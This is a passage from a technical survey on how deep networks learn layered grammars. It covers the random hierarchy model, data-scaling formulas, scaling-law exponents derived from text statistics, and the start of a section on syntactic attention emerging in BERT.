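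The closest experiment with a real language model changes the length of the prompt instead of the amount of training. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Llama 3 reads sequences in which each word is linked to the previous one on a ring or a square grid. As the prompt gets longer, the model gives more probability to words that can come next, and its internal representations rearrange to reflect the ring or grid. Copying pairs from earlier in the prompt doesn't fully explain the improvement.

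But this task doesn't reward the inference that percolation requires. Every word on the grid has a path to every other, so a model that treated each path as a link would accept every word as a possible next step. A later study, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), finds that models often can't use such representations flexibly, even when the representations reflect the graph correctly.

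## The random hierarchy model: how much data a deep network needs to learn a layered grammar

The percolation model predicted roughly how the start of one gain would shift as the vocabulary grew, but not the training step at which it would start. A layered grammar allows a more exact prediction. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model (RHM), a family of layered grammars with randomly chosen production rules. They derived a formula for the number of examples a deep network needs to learn such a grammar, and tested it on grammars of different sizes.

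### Building one input by hand

In the random hierarchy model (RHM), a class label generates a string of symbols through L levels of rules, and the network must predict the class from the string. Each rule replaces one symbol with s symbols from the level below, and every symbol has m different expansions. Cagnetta and colleagues compare the levels to the parts of a picture. For example, a face contains eyes, a nose and a mouth, which are made of simpler shapes, and each part can take several forms.

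Here is a small grammar with two classes, L = 3, s = 2 and m = 2:

| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| Classes | X → A B or C A; Y → B B or A C |
| Upper symbols | A → p q or r r; B → q p or r q; C → p p or q r |
| Lower symbols | p → 1 3 or 2 2; q → 3 1 or 1 2; r → 2 3 or 3 3 |

To generate an example of class X, choose one of the possible expansions at random each time:

1. X becomes A B.
2. A becomes r r and B becomes q p, which gives r r q p.
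3. These four symbols become 2 3, 3 3, 1 2 and 2 2, which gives 2 3 3 3 1 2 2 2.

The network sees only the eight digits and the label X. It never sees the letters in between.

Groups that come from the same symbol are interchangeable, and Cagnetta and colleagues call them synonyms. Changing the second pair from 3 3 to 2 3 has no effect on the class, because both pairs stand for r. Changing 3 3 to 3 1 instead turns r into q. The first half of the string then stands for B instead of A, and the class becomes Y. Both changes alter a single digit, so a network can't classify strings by how similar they look.

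The researchers draw the rules at random once for each grammar and keep them fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so each group of s symbols has at most one possible parent, and a string has only one possible class. If each level has v symbols, there are v^s possible groups, so the total number of expansions, mv, can't be larger than v^s.

A string has d = s^L symbols. In the small grammar, generating one takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices between two expansions, so each class has 2^7 = 128 strings. In general, each class has m^((d−1)/(s−1)) strings, a number that grows exponentially with d.

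### The number of examples required

Cagnetta and colleagues find that a deep network learns the task from about

P* ≈ n_c·m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Since L equals ln d / ln s, the factor m^L is the same as d^(ln m / ln s), which is a fixed power of the string length. With pairs and eight expansions per symbol, the power is 3, so doubling the length of the string multiplies the data needed by eight.

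The table shows what this means for grammars with eight classes, eight symbols per level, pairs and eight expansions per symbol.

| Levels | String length | Possible strings | Examples needed by a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 × 10^28 | 262,144 |

With three levels, the network needs to see only about one string in 4,000 to classify nearly all the rest.

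Networks with a single hidden layer did far worse. They did little better than guessing until they had trained on a substantial share of all possible strings, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with string length. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this on two-level grammars, so the claim about deeper grammars is an extrapolation.

Depth alone isn't enough, since deep networks also failed when trained in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move from their starting values and the network doesn't develop new internal features. Their error stayed well above zero even when the training set contained almost every possible string.

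### Why correlations set the threshold

A network that had learned which groups of symbols are interchangeable could replace each group with its parent symbol, halving the length of the string when s = 2. Repeating this L times would give the class. But the training data doesn't label the interchangeable groups, so the network has to infer them.

The class labels contain a clue. In the small grammar, the first pair of digits changes the odds of each class:

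| First pair | Parent | Probability that the class is X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 3 or 2 2 | p | 2/3 |
| 3 1 or 1 2 | q | 1/2 |
| 2 3 or 3 3 | r | 1/3 |

Interchangeable pairs always give the same probability for each class, because a pair is related to the class only through its parent. Pairs with different parents usually give different probabilities, because randomly chosen rules rarely make them equal. So a learner can find which pairs are interchangeable by counting how often each pair occurs with each class.

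Those counts are unreliable in a small dataset, and this sets the threshold. In the grammar with three levels and eight of everything, two successive choices among eight expansions lead from a class to the parent of a given pair. There are therefore 64 routes to eight possible parents, or eight routes per parent on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number typically differs from eight by about √8, or 35 per cent, and this difference is the signal.

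The noise comes from the limited number of examples. There are 8 classes and 64 possible pairs, so a dataset of P examples contains about P/512 that belong to a given class and have a given pair in a given position. This count varies randomly by about √(512/P) of its average.

| Training examples | Average count | Noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 | 71% | 35% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 35% | 35% |
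| 16,384 | 32 | 18% | 35% |
| 65,536 | 128 | 9% | 35% |

In general, the signal is √(v/m^(L−1)) and the noise is √(n_c·m·v/P). They are equal when P = n_c·m^L, whatever the vocabulary size v. This calculation treats the routes as independent, but a longer one that accounts for their dependence gives the same answer for large m and n_c.

The lowest level is the hardest because it is furthest from the label. Once the network can replace each pair with its parent, the remaining problem has one fewer level and needs only an eighth as many examples. In the small grammar, the probability of class X is 1, 1/2 or 0 when the first pair of hidden letters stands for C, A or B, respectively. These probabilities are three times as far apart as those for pairs of digits. A dataset large enough for the lowest level is therefore more than large enough for all the others, and the network should learn every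 level at about the same dataset size.

Cagnetta and colleagues also show how gradient descent can use the counts. They analyse a simple network that sees only one group of symbols and starts with equal weights in its first layer. After one training step, the change in its response to each group depends only on how often the group occurred with each class. Interchangeable groups therefore get nearly the same response once the dataset is large enough for their counts to match.

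As a control, they built grammars in which every group is equally common in every class, at every level. These grammars have the same layered structure but no correlation between groups and classes. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible strings. With two classes, two symbols and two expansions, the task becomes the parity problem. A hierarchy therefore helps a network only if its lower levels correlate with the label.

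### What happens inside the network

For most experiments, Cagnetta and colleagues used convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every part of the input. Each layer combined s neighbouring positions, so the design already matched the grammar. They trained each network until its loss on the training data was almost zero, and averaged the results over ten grammars and starting points. As the dataset grew, test error fell along an S-shaped curve from the level of random guessing to almost zero. They defined P* as the dataset size at which test error was a tenth of the error from random guessing. P* closely followed n_c·m^L as they varied the number of classes, expansions and levels.

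Deep networks without the matching design also learned the task, but needed about s^L times as much data. For the three-level grammar, that means about 33,000 examples instead of 4,096. Extra layers made little difference.

To see whether the networks had learned the synonyms, the researchers replaced all the groups at one level with interchangeable ones and measured how much each layer's activity changed. They divided this change by the average difference in activity between two unrelated strings. A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer's activity about as much as switching to an unrelated string would, and 0 means that it doesn't change the activity.

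This sensitivity also followed an S-shaped curve. When the researchers divided the dataset size by n_c·m^L, the curves from different grammars coincided. In the grammar with three levels and eight of everything, the second layer and those above it became insensitive to swaps of visible pairs. Layers from the third up became insensitive to swaps one level higher in the grammar, and layers from the fourth up to swaps at the top level. All these changes came at the same dataset size as the fall in test error. Sensitivity is a continuous measure, so the choice of metric can't explain the jump.

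Cagnetta and colleagues also applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They guessed that the pictures have three levels and 5 to 15 expansions per feature, for which the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples. They consider this comparable with what modern networks need. But the estimate spans a factor of about 30, and nobody has measured the number of levels or expansions in photographs, so the comparison is weak support for the formula.

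### How sudden the gain is

The RHM predicts a sudden gain along one axis of scale, the amount of training data. The networks were wide enough that extra neurons did not help, and each was trained to the end, so the experiments do not show how large a network must be or how abruptly it improves during training.

The evidence for a jump is the S-shape of the measured curves. A formula for P* is not enough to show one. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, points out that researchers can define a sample complexity for any falling curve, including a smooth power law, by choosing an error level and finding where the curve reaches it.

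The counting argument predicts the dataset size at which the test error should fall, but not the exact shape of the curve. Noise shrinks as the inverse square root of the dataset size, so reducing it from twice the signal to half the signal takes 16 times as much data. The test error can change faster because the network usually has to recognise every group in the string, so its overall success rate is roughly the product of its success rates on the separate groups.

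Because the sensitivity curves line up after rescaling, the transition is about equally wide on a logarithmic axis for small and large grammars, so on a linear axis it widens as the grammar gets harder. If a grammar with m = 8 goes from little to almost complete learning between 2,000 and 10,000 examples, the same grammar with one more level should do so between about 16,000 and 80,000.

The RHM also differs from the multitask parity problem, where each skill appears at its own point, because the network learns all the levels together. The test error alone would show one large gain, even though the network had learned three sets of rules. An extra level multiplies the data needed by m, much as an extra hop multiplied the data needed for multi-hop questions.

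### A proof that deep networks can learn the grammar

The 2023 argument combined approximate calculations with experiments. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network trained by gradient descent can learn an RHM from about m^L examples, apart from factors that grow much more slowly. The number of training steps and the width of the network also stay within a fixed power of m^L, apart from similar factors. The proof requires that:

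- every level has the same number of symbols, and every symbol has exactly m equally likely expansions;
- no two symbols share an expansion;
- no permitted group is too rare in the first position of its level;
- groups with different parents give class probabilities that differ by at least about m^(−l/2), where l is the number of levels between the group and the class.

Ren and colleagues show that randomly chosen rules are very likely to meet the last two conditions if m, s and the vocabulary grow slowly with string length and the first symbol of each group is evenly distributed. The network must also be given s so that it can divide the string into the right groups.

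They train one layer at a time, starting with the one that reads the visible symbols:

1. Train the layer to predict the class from the first group alone. One group rarely determines the class, so the best the layer can do is output the probability of each class given that group. Interchangeable groups get almost the same list of probabilities, which can serve as a name for their hidden parent.
2. Apply this layer to every group in the string, which produces a shorter string of such lists.
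3. Pass these lists through a fixed random function that makes similar lists almost identical and different lists almost unrelated. Train the next layer to predict the class from the first group of the shorter string.
4. Repeat until one group remains. It now contains all the information in the original string, so the last layer can identify the class.

In the small grammar, the first layer would learn to give class X a probability of about 2/3 for the pairs 1 3 and 2 2, and about 1/3 for 2 3 and 3 3. The second layer then receives nearly the same input for 1 3 and 2 2, so it can learn the next level of the grammar without having to learn that the two pairs are interchangeable.

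Ren and colleagues prove that small errors do not grow out of control from layer to layer, because demanding much greater accuracy at one level only slightly raises the accuracy required at the level below. The number of examples for each stage is proportional to m^l, so the stage closest to the visible symbols uses most of them, about 88 per cent with m = 8 and three levels.

The proof confirms that m^L examples are enough, but it does not establish a sudden gain, which would also require proving that networks fail with substantially fewer examples. That shallow networks need exponentially more data remains a conjecture supported by experiments. The proof also relies on an artificial training procedure in which each layer learns separately from new examples, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the layers at once.

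### When some rules are much more common than others

In the basic RHM, all m expansions of a symbol are equally likely, so the network has enough data to learn them all at about the same point. Words and phrases in real text have very unequal frequencies. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, changed one level of the grammar so that the k-th most common expansion of each symbol has a probability f_k proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is a positive constant. They set the number of classes equal to v. The number of examples needed to learn the k-th expansion is then

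P_k = v·m^(L−1) / f_k

A rare expansion needs more data, and the network can't work it out from the common ones. If the unequal frequencies are at the lowest level, and the network classifies a string correctly only when it knows all s^(L−1) of the groups in it, the error is

1 − (sum of f_k over the learned expansions)^(s^(L−1))

For the grammar with three levels and eight of everything, a = 1 gives the following values.

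| Training examples | Expansions learned per symbol | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1 of 8 | 82% |
| 3,100 | 2 of 8 | 55% |
| 7,000 | 3 of 8 | 37% |
| 12,500 | 4 of 8 | 25% |
| 50,000 | 8 of 8 | 0% |

With equally likely expansions, the error would drop at around 4,100 examples. With unequal frequencies, it starts to fall earlier and does so over a much wider range of training set sizes. When m is large, the error stays flat for a long stretch, up to about v·m^(L−1) examples, and then falls as P^(−a/(1+a)). The grammar's depth therefore determines how many examples the network needs before it improves at all, and the rule frequencies determine how slowly the error falls after that.

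The exponent is the same as the data exponent in Michaud and colleagues' quantization model. In effect, each expansion is a quantum that the network learns at its own point. But each string needs several quanta at once, and the network can't learn any of them until the correlations with the class are strong enough to detect.

The curves measured for convolutional networks agreed closely with the predictions for different values of a and m. Moving the unequal frequencies to the other level of a two-level grammar gave a similar curve. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart made the frequencies unequal at only one level at a time, but they expect the same exponent when the frequencies are unequal at every level.

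This result limits how well the RHM can explain sudden gains in practice. On a classification task with a deep hierarchy and unequal rule frequencies, accuracy should show a long plateau followed by gradual improvement. An abrupt rise to near-perfect accuracy requires rules of similar frequency, or a test that uses only the common rules.

### Blank symbols and trees of varying shape

Real inputs also contain parts that don't matter. A few lines are enough to draw a recognisable dog, and it still looks like a dog if they move slightly. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds blanks to the RHM. Each informative symbol occupies a random position in a block with s₀ blanks, and every blank expands into more blanks at the next level.

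Convolutional networks needed about (s₀ + 1)² times as much data with the blanks as without them. Locally connected networks, which have separate weights for each position, needed about (s₀ + 1)^L times as much, because each weight receives an informative symbol in only a small fraction of the examples. With one blank per symbol and three levels, these factors are 4 and 8. Tomasini and Wyart can explain the factor for locally connected networks, but not the exponent of 2 for convolutional ones.

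The error still stays high as the dataset grows and then falls rapidly, but the fall takes a larger dataset than before. At the dataset size where the error falls, the network also stops distinguishing between synonyms and between strings that differ only in the positions of their symbols. Something similar may happen with photographs. On CIFAR-10, networks that are less sensitive to small distortions also make fewer errors, but nobody has yet found a way to swap synonyms in real images to test the prediction about synonyms.

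Blanks leave the shape of the tree fixed, so the same positions always form a group, whereas in sentences the grouping varies. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let each symbol expand into either two or three others. With three levels, a string can have from 8 to 27 symbols, and the network has to work out where each group begins and ends.

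Varying lengths also create ambiguity. Suppose one symbol expands into a b c and another into a b. When a b c appears in a string, it may come from the first symbol, or from the second followed by a group that begins with c. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) points out that b c may also be a group of its own, preceded by one that ends in a. Similarly, in an English sentence that begins "The complex houses", "houses" could be a noun or a verb.

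Parley and colleagues find that the amount of data needed still follows a power law in the number of rules and the vocabulary size. It is again the amount at which correlations between the class and short runs of neighbouring symbols rise above the noise, and both convolutional networks and transformers match the predictions. Correlations with the class help the network decide which possible grouping is right. But if a grammar uses too many of the possible groups, whole strings become ambiguous, and even a learner that knew every rule could not always identify the class.

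### Why the threshold depends on the training task

The grammar can be learned from less data than n_c·m^L. Cagnetta and colleagues tested a method that alternates single training steps with explicit clustering of similar groups. It compares the counts for all the classes together, which reduces the data needed by a factor of about √n_c.

Changing what the network predicts can make a much larger difference. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies networks that predict their own internal representations of nearby parts of the input. In classification, each unresolved rule between a group and the label multiplies the data needed by m, so deeper grammars need more. A network that predicts its own representations always compares neighbours on the level it has just learned, and the distance between them is the same at every level. It should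 therefore need only about v·m³ examples, apart from logarithmic factors, whatever the depth.

With six levels, and with v, m and the number of classes all equal to 8, classification would need about 2.1 million examples, while v·m³ is 4,096. In experiments, the number of examples needed grew as m^3.1 for a clustering algorithm and m^2.9 for a neural network, close to the predicted m³. The method finds all the hidden levels but not the classes, because the strings contain no information about which top-level groups share a label.

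Language models learn by predicting missing or upcoming tokens, not from class labels or, usually, from their own representations. In the RHM, a network trained this way learns the levels of the grammar one after another as the dataset grows.

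## From layered grammars to real text: predicting how language model loss falls with data

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks on strings from the random hierarchy model to predict the last token instead of a class label. As the dataset grew, the networks learned one level of the grammar after another, and the loss fell in steps. The average loss of a real language model falls smoothly with more data, but a version of the same theory can predict how fast it falls, using two measurements of the training text.

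### Why more data gives a longer usable context

In a grammar with three levels where every symbol expands into a pair, each string has eight tokens. The seventh and eighth tokens have the same parent, so they are strongly correlated. The fifth and sixth share only a grandparent with the eighth, and the first four share only the symbol at the top. If each symbol has m possible expansions, each extra level between two tokens and their nearest common ancestor divides their typical correlation by m.

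Chance coincidences in a dataset of P strings produce false correlations, which shrink as 1/√P. Detecting a correlation that is m times weaker therefore takes m² times as much data. A network can start to use the tokens that share an ancestor ℓ levels up when the dataset reaches about

P_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − f)

Here v is the number of symbols per level, and f is the share of possible groups that the grammar allows, which is m/v when symbols expand into pairs. For v = 32 and m = 8, the theory gives these values:

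| Preceding tokens used | Strings needed | Average number of possible last tokens | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 340 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.54 |

The loss of transformers trained on this grammar fell in steps close to the predicted ones. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the context, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step, so the later gains came from using more distant tokens.

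The grammar has about 67 million strings, so 1.4 million examples are far too few for a network to memorise every context. Instead, it can group pairs of tokens that have the same correlation with the last token, and treat each group as one hidden symbol. Convolutional networks trained on a similar grammar with four levels appeared to do this. At each level, their internal activity stopped differing between interchangeable groups at about the dataset size where the loss dropped.

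Together, the steps follow an approximate power law. Each new level multiplies the data needed by m² and the removable loss by about f, so the removable loss falls as P to the power ln f / (2 ln m), or P^(−1/3) in this example. This power law arises because correlations weaken with distance. It can't come from differences in skill frequency, as in Michaud and colleagues' model, because all the rules here are equally common.

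### Convolutional networks need less data per level

The exponent also depends on the network. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and convolutional networks on the same grammars, with new strings at every training step. Both learned in steps, but the loss of the convolutional networks fell much faster.

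A convolutional network shares its weights across positions, so once it has learned interchangeable pairs from nearby tokens, it can recognise them everywhere. It can then compare the last token with distant hidden symbols, which correlate with that token more strongly than the visible tokens below them do. After the second step, each level should therefore multiply the data needed by only m. A transformer doesn't have this advantage built in, so its factor stays at m².

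With v = 16 and m = 4, the theory predicts exponents of 1 for the convolutional network and 0.5 for the transformer. The measured curves agreed with the predictions for these and several other grammars. Training the transformer with plain gradient descent instead of Adam delayed its progress but didn't change the exponent.

To find out whether the shared weights were responsible, the researchers tested locally connected networks, which lack them. These networks matched the convolutional ones for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformer's rate.

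### A first check on real text

Cagnetta and Wyart looked for the same link between data and context in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, which they split into single characters. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell as distance to the power −1.4. Learning to use characters twice as far back should therefore take about seven times as much data (2^2.8).

They trained small transformers with different context lengths. With a long context, the loss followed a power law without visible steps. With a shorter context, the loss levelled off at some dataset size, which grew with context length as predicted. After rescaling, the curves for different context lengths lined up on both datasets. This supported the predicted growth in usable context, but the exponent of the power law still came from fitting the loss curves.

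### Two measurements that predict the exponent

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict that exponent too, using two properties of the text:

- **β, the decay of correlations.** For every pair of tokens, count how often they occur n places apart and subtract the number expected by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table falls roughly as n^(−β).
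- **γ, the value of extra context.** H_n is the lowest possible average loss for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. It approaches its final value H_∞ roughly as n^(−γ).

The argument has three steps. Sampling noise falls as P^(−1/2), where P is now the number of training tokens, so the model can detect correlations up to a distance n* at which (n*)^(−β) equals P^(−1/2). This gives

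n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

Next, assume that the model quickly learns to make good use of any tokens within that distance. Its loss is then limited mainly by the tokens it can't yet use, and is close to H at n*. Putting n* into the formula for H gives

L(P) − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

In the layered grammar with v = 32 and m = 8, γ is 2 and β is 3, which gives the same exponent of 1/3 as before. The new formula replaces the properties of the grammar with quantities that researchers can measure in any text.

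They tested it on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For each dataset size, they trained models from scratch that were large enough that only the amount of data limited the loss. The uncertainties on the measured exponents below are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and the other uncertainties are standard errors.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
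|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, 5 smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, 8 smallest datasets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, 12 smallest datasets | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

Halving the removable loss takes about 42 times as much data if the exponent is 0.185, and about 137 times as much if it is 0.141.

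The agreement is impressive for a formula with no constant fitted to the loss curve it predicts. A second test also supports the formula. The researchers plotted the loss separately for each context length n, then rescaled the data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^(−γ). The curves had looked very different before rescaling but nearly coincided afterward. The researchers also checked the assumption of fast learning on TinyStories, for contexts of up to 12 tokens. As assumed, the loss due to poor use of the available tokens fell faster than the average loss.

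The estimates of γ and β have limitations. The researchers could not measure H_n by counting because there are far too many possible contexts, so they estimated γ from the losses of their best-trained language models. Other model designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but the estimate is not fully independent of the models whose learning it helps to predict. For WikiText, the central estimate of γ uses only the three shortest contexts, and β describes correlations only up to 32 tokens, beyond which they decay differently.

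On TinyStories, the measured exponent also drifts down as the fit includes larger datasets, until the middle of its range lies below the prediction. The researchers expect the formula to fail once the usable context approaches a model's maximum context length. The two datasets are also a weak test of whether the formula tracks differences between texts, because the predictions differ by only about 1.6 times their combined standard error.

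One model, a Llama-style transformer trained on TinyStories, fits less well. Its rescaled curves line up best with β at about 0.65, which would give an exponent of 0.25, but its average loss is still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues do not explain this mismatch.

### Why the steps disappear

In the layered grammar, the tokens four to seven places back are all related to the last token through an ancestor at the same level. They correlate equally strongly with it, so they become useful at about the same dataset size. Learning the next level takes m² times as much data, and the loss stays nearly flat in between.

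In real text, correlations fall more or less continuously. On TinyStories, using an 11th token of context takes about 18 per cent more data than using a 10th, whereas learning the next level of the grammar with m = 8 takes 64 times as much data. The gains on real text come so close together that they form a smooth curve.

Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the steps to three simplifications in the grammar: its tree has a fixed shape, its rules are equally common, and it has no ambiguity. In a real sentence, two words five places apart may belong to the same phrase or to different clauses, so the same distance can correspond to different levels of the tree. Rules that differ in frequency would blur the steps further. In the classification version of the task, the data needed to learn a rule is inversely proportional to the rule's frequency. If the same holds for predicting tokens, then with m =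 8 a network would need about as much data to learn a rule 64 times rarer than average as to learn an average rule one level up.

### Longer context is not proof of grammar levels

The correct exponents are good evidence that these models use longer contexts as their training data grows. They also suggest that the models don't simply memorise contexts, because the data needed would then grow exponentially with context length and learning would be too slow to fit the formula.

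These results don't show that the models learn levels of grammar. The formula contains no tree or hidden symbols, so it predicts the same exponent for any text with the same γ and β, whatever process produced the text. The experiments also covered a short range. The usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, while large language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

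The exponent also doesn't imply that any ability jumps. For a fixed context length, the theory describes a loss that falls and then levels off, which is the opposite of a sudden gain. The benefit from a token at one particular distance comes closest to a jump, since it stays near zero until the dataset passes a threshold and then rises. But each distance contributes little to the average loss, and an ability that draws on many distances would improve gradually.

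Researchers could test this by measuring how much data a model needs to learn a grammatical task, such as subject-verb agreement, at several distances. The theory suggests that a model trained on TinyStories should need about 11 times as much data to learn agreement across 20 tokens as across 5. This prediction is rough because the strongest correlation at a given distance may be unrelated to agreement.

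Comparing internal representations gives indirect evidence about grammar levels. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs of artificial languages that share the upper rules of a layered grammar but differ in their lower rules and symbols. The best possible predictor works up from the visible tokens to the shared hidden symbols, then back down to the next token. If successive layers of a network carry out these steps, the representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar in the middle layers.

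Transformers trained on the artificial languages showed this pattern, and so did the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on English and Polish. The theory also correctly predicted that translations would look more alike after the researchers removed the part of each layer that they could predict linearly from the previous layer. Still, a model could represent shared meaning in its middle layers without organising it as a grammar tree.

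### Irregular trees and sparse rules

Varying the shape of the tree makes a grammar harder to learn, but correlations still determine how much harder. Parley and colleagues, whose symbols expand into either two or three others, derive the approximate number of examples needed to classify a string:

P* ∝ (p₂²/2)^(1−L) · v·m₃·m₂^(L−1)

L is the number of levels, p₂ is the probability that a symbol expands into two parts, and m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-part and three-part rules per symbol. The strongest signal comes from trees that branch in two at every level except the last. When half of all expansions have two parts, each extra level multiplies the data needed by 8m₂.

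When the grammar used very few of the possible groups, the data needed grew as v². When it used a quarter of them and had three levels, the growth was v^5, so doubling the vocabulary multiplied the data needed by 32. In both cases, the learning curves lined up after rescaling. In highly ambiguous grammars, the networks still reached the lowest loss that the ambiguity allowed. These results are for classification, using trees whose branches all have the same number of levels. Parley and colleagues expect token prediction in these grammars to proceed from short to long correlations too, but leave testing this to future work.

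The strict order of levels is less robust. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) used random grammars in which each symbol could expand into any pair of symbols, but with very unequal probabilities. One setting controls how unequal they are. In a dense grammar, each symbol has many fairly common expansions, while in a sparse grammar it has only a few common ones. Transformers saw the first three tokens of a four-token string and predicted the last.

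| Grammar | How the loss falls | Growth in training time with vocabulary size V |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | First drop, using only the neighbouring token | V |
| Dense | Second drop, using all three tokens | V³ |
| Sparse | One drop, using all three tokens | √V |

With 48 symbols, the plateau between the two drops in the dense grammar spanned roughly three orders of magnitude in training time. Doubling the vocabulary doubles the time to the first drop and multiplies the time to the second by eight. In the sparse grammar, the network learned both levels together, even though the more distant tokens carried relatively more information than in the dense grammar.

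A hierarchy in the data therefore doesn't guarantee stepwise learning. A network may also learn several levels in a single drop, and the loss curve alone would not show this. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derive the growth as V and √V for a simple linear model trained with Adam, but they have no derivation for V³. They tested only strings of two or four tokens and do not estimate how sparse natural language is in this sense.

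### Fitting trees to real text

If the tree structure of these grammars captures something important about language, a model built as a tree should predict real text well. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a model, called a tree-gram. The tree-gram merges neighbouring tokens layer by layer until few enough remain to predict the next token, and learns from the text what the merged symbols represent.

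On TinyStories, tree-grams came close to the best achievable loss for contexts of up to about eight tokens. With longer contexts, they fell behind deep transformers of the same size but still beat several older methods. Das and colleagues note that poor training settings could explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that language lacks a tree structure.

The shape of the tree had little effect on the final loss. Seven arrangements of the merges reached nearly the same loss, differing mainly on the last few tokens. When a model could select from thousands of arrangements for each sequence, it came to use a few of them most often, but which ones depended on the random seed. The researchers draw no linguistic conclusions from these shapes. A model can therefore benefit from combining tokens in layers without recovering the grammatical structure of its sentences.

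### When written reasoning provably helps

A language model's context is limited by its design as well as by its training data. In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when a model writes a text longer than its context. They assumed that the model predicts as well as possible from the tokens in its context, and compared its output with the true language.

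In the first language, every node of a hidden tree has the value +1 or −1. Each child copies its parent with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets a random value. The text is the bottom row, which has 6,561 values when the tree has eight levels and every node has three children. The value at the top biases the whole text slightly toward that value, much as the answer to a yes-or-no question should influence the whole of a long reply.

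A model with a short context loses this overall direction, so the sum of its values varies too little from one text to the next. The variance of the sum falls by a factor of about 3 × 0.9², or 2.43, for each further level of the tree that the context does not cover.

In the second language, each node has one of several colours, which must never match its parent's. When nodes have enough children, the colours in the bottom row usually determine all the hidden ones. A model with a limited context then writes stretches that are possible on their own but contradict one another. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that the full text is very likely to be impossible in the language, even if the context covers a fixed fraction of the text.

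Written notes remove the problem in both languages. The model needs to record only the values along the path from the top of the tree to its current position, and some of their neighbours. These notes grow with the logarithm of the text's length, whereas a model without notes needs a context that grows in proportion to the text.

Experiments with transformers agreed with the theory. Models with notes closely matched the variance of the 6,561-value texts using a context of 64 tokens. In the colour language, models with notes almost always produced valid texts of 4,096 colours, while models with short contexts and no notes almost never did.

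The notes preserve information that would otherwise drop out of the context, whereas written reasoning in multi-hop questions gives the model more steps of computation. The researchers put the right notes into the training data, so the results don't show that a model would learn on its own what to write down. Real text may also lack such a compact summary.

Without notes, the variance in the first language grows smoothly, roughly as the context length to the power 0.8, while in the second the theory predicts that the share of valid texts stays near zero until the context covers the whole tree. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because one contradiction makes an entire text invalid. Counting the contradictions in each text would show whether the model improves gradually as the context grows.

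## Syntax in BERT: an internal structure that appears just before grammatical ability

A model can use longer contexts as its data grows without learning any grammar. A more direct test of grammar learning is to check whether the model's attention heads link grammatically related words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked these links during BERT's training. The links appeared abruptly, shortly before BERT became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers then weakened and strengthened the links to test whether this ability depended on them.

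### Measuring grammar inside and outside the network

BERT is trained by masked language modelling, in which it predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The training program hides 15 per cent of the tokens in a passage, and only these count towards the loss.

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of both "bird" and "nests" is "builds". Each link has a type, such as subject, object or adjective. If "nests" is hidden, "builds" and "ugly" are the most useful clues for guessing it.

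During ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in one type of link, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure (SAS). They measure it in three steps:

1. For a given head and word, find the other word with the strongest attention to or from it. This is the head's guess at the parent.
2. For each type of link, keep the head that guesses right most often.
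3. Calculate the share of all words for which the chosen head finds the right parent.

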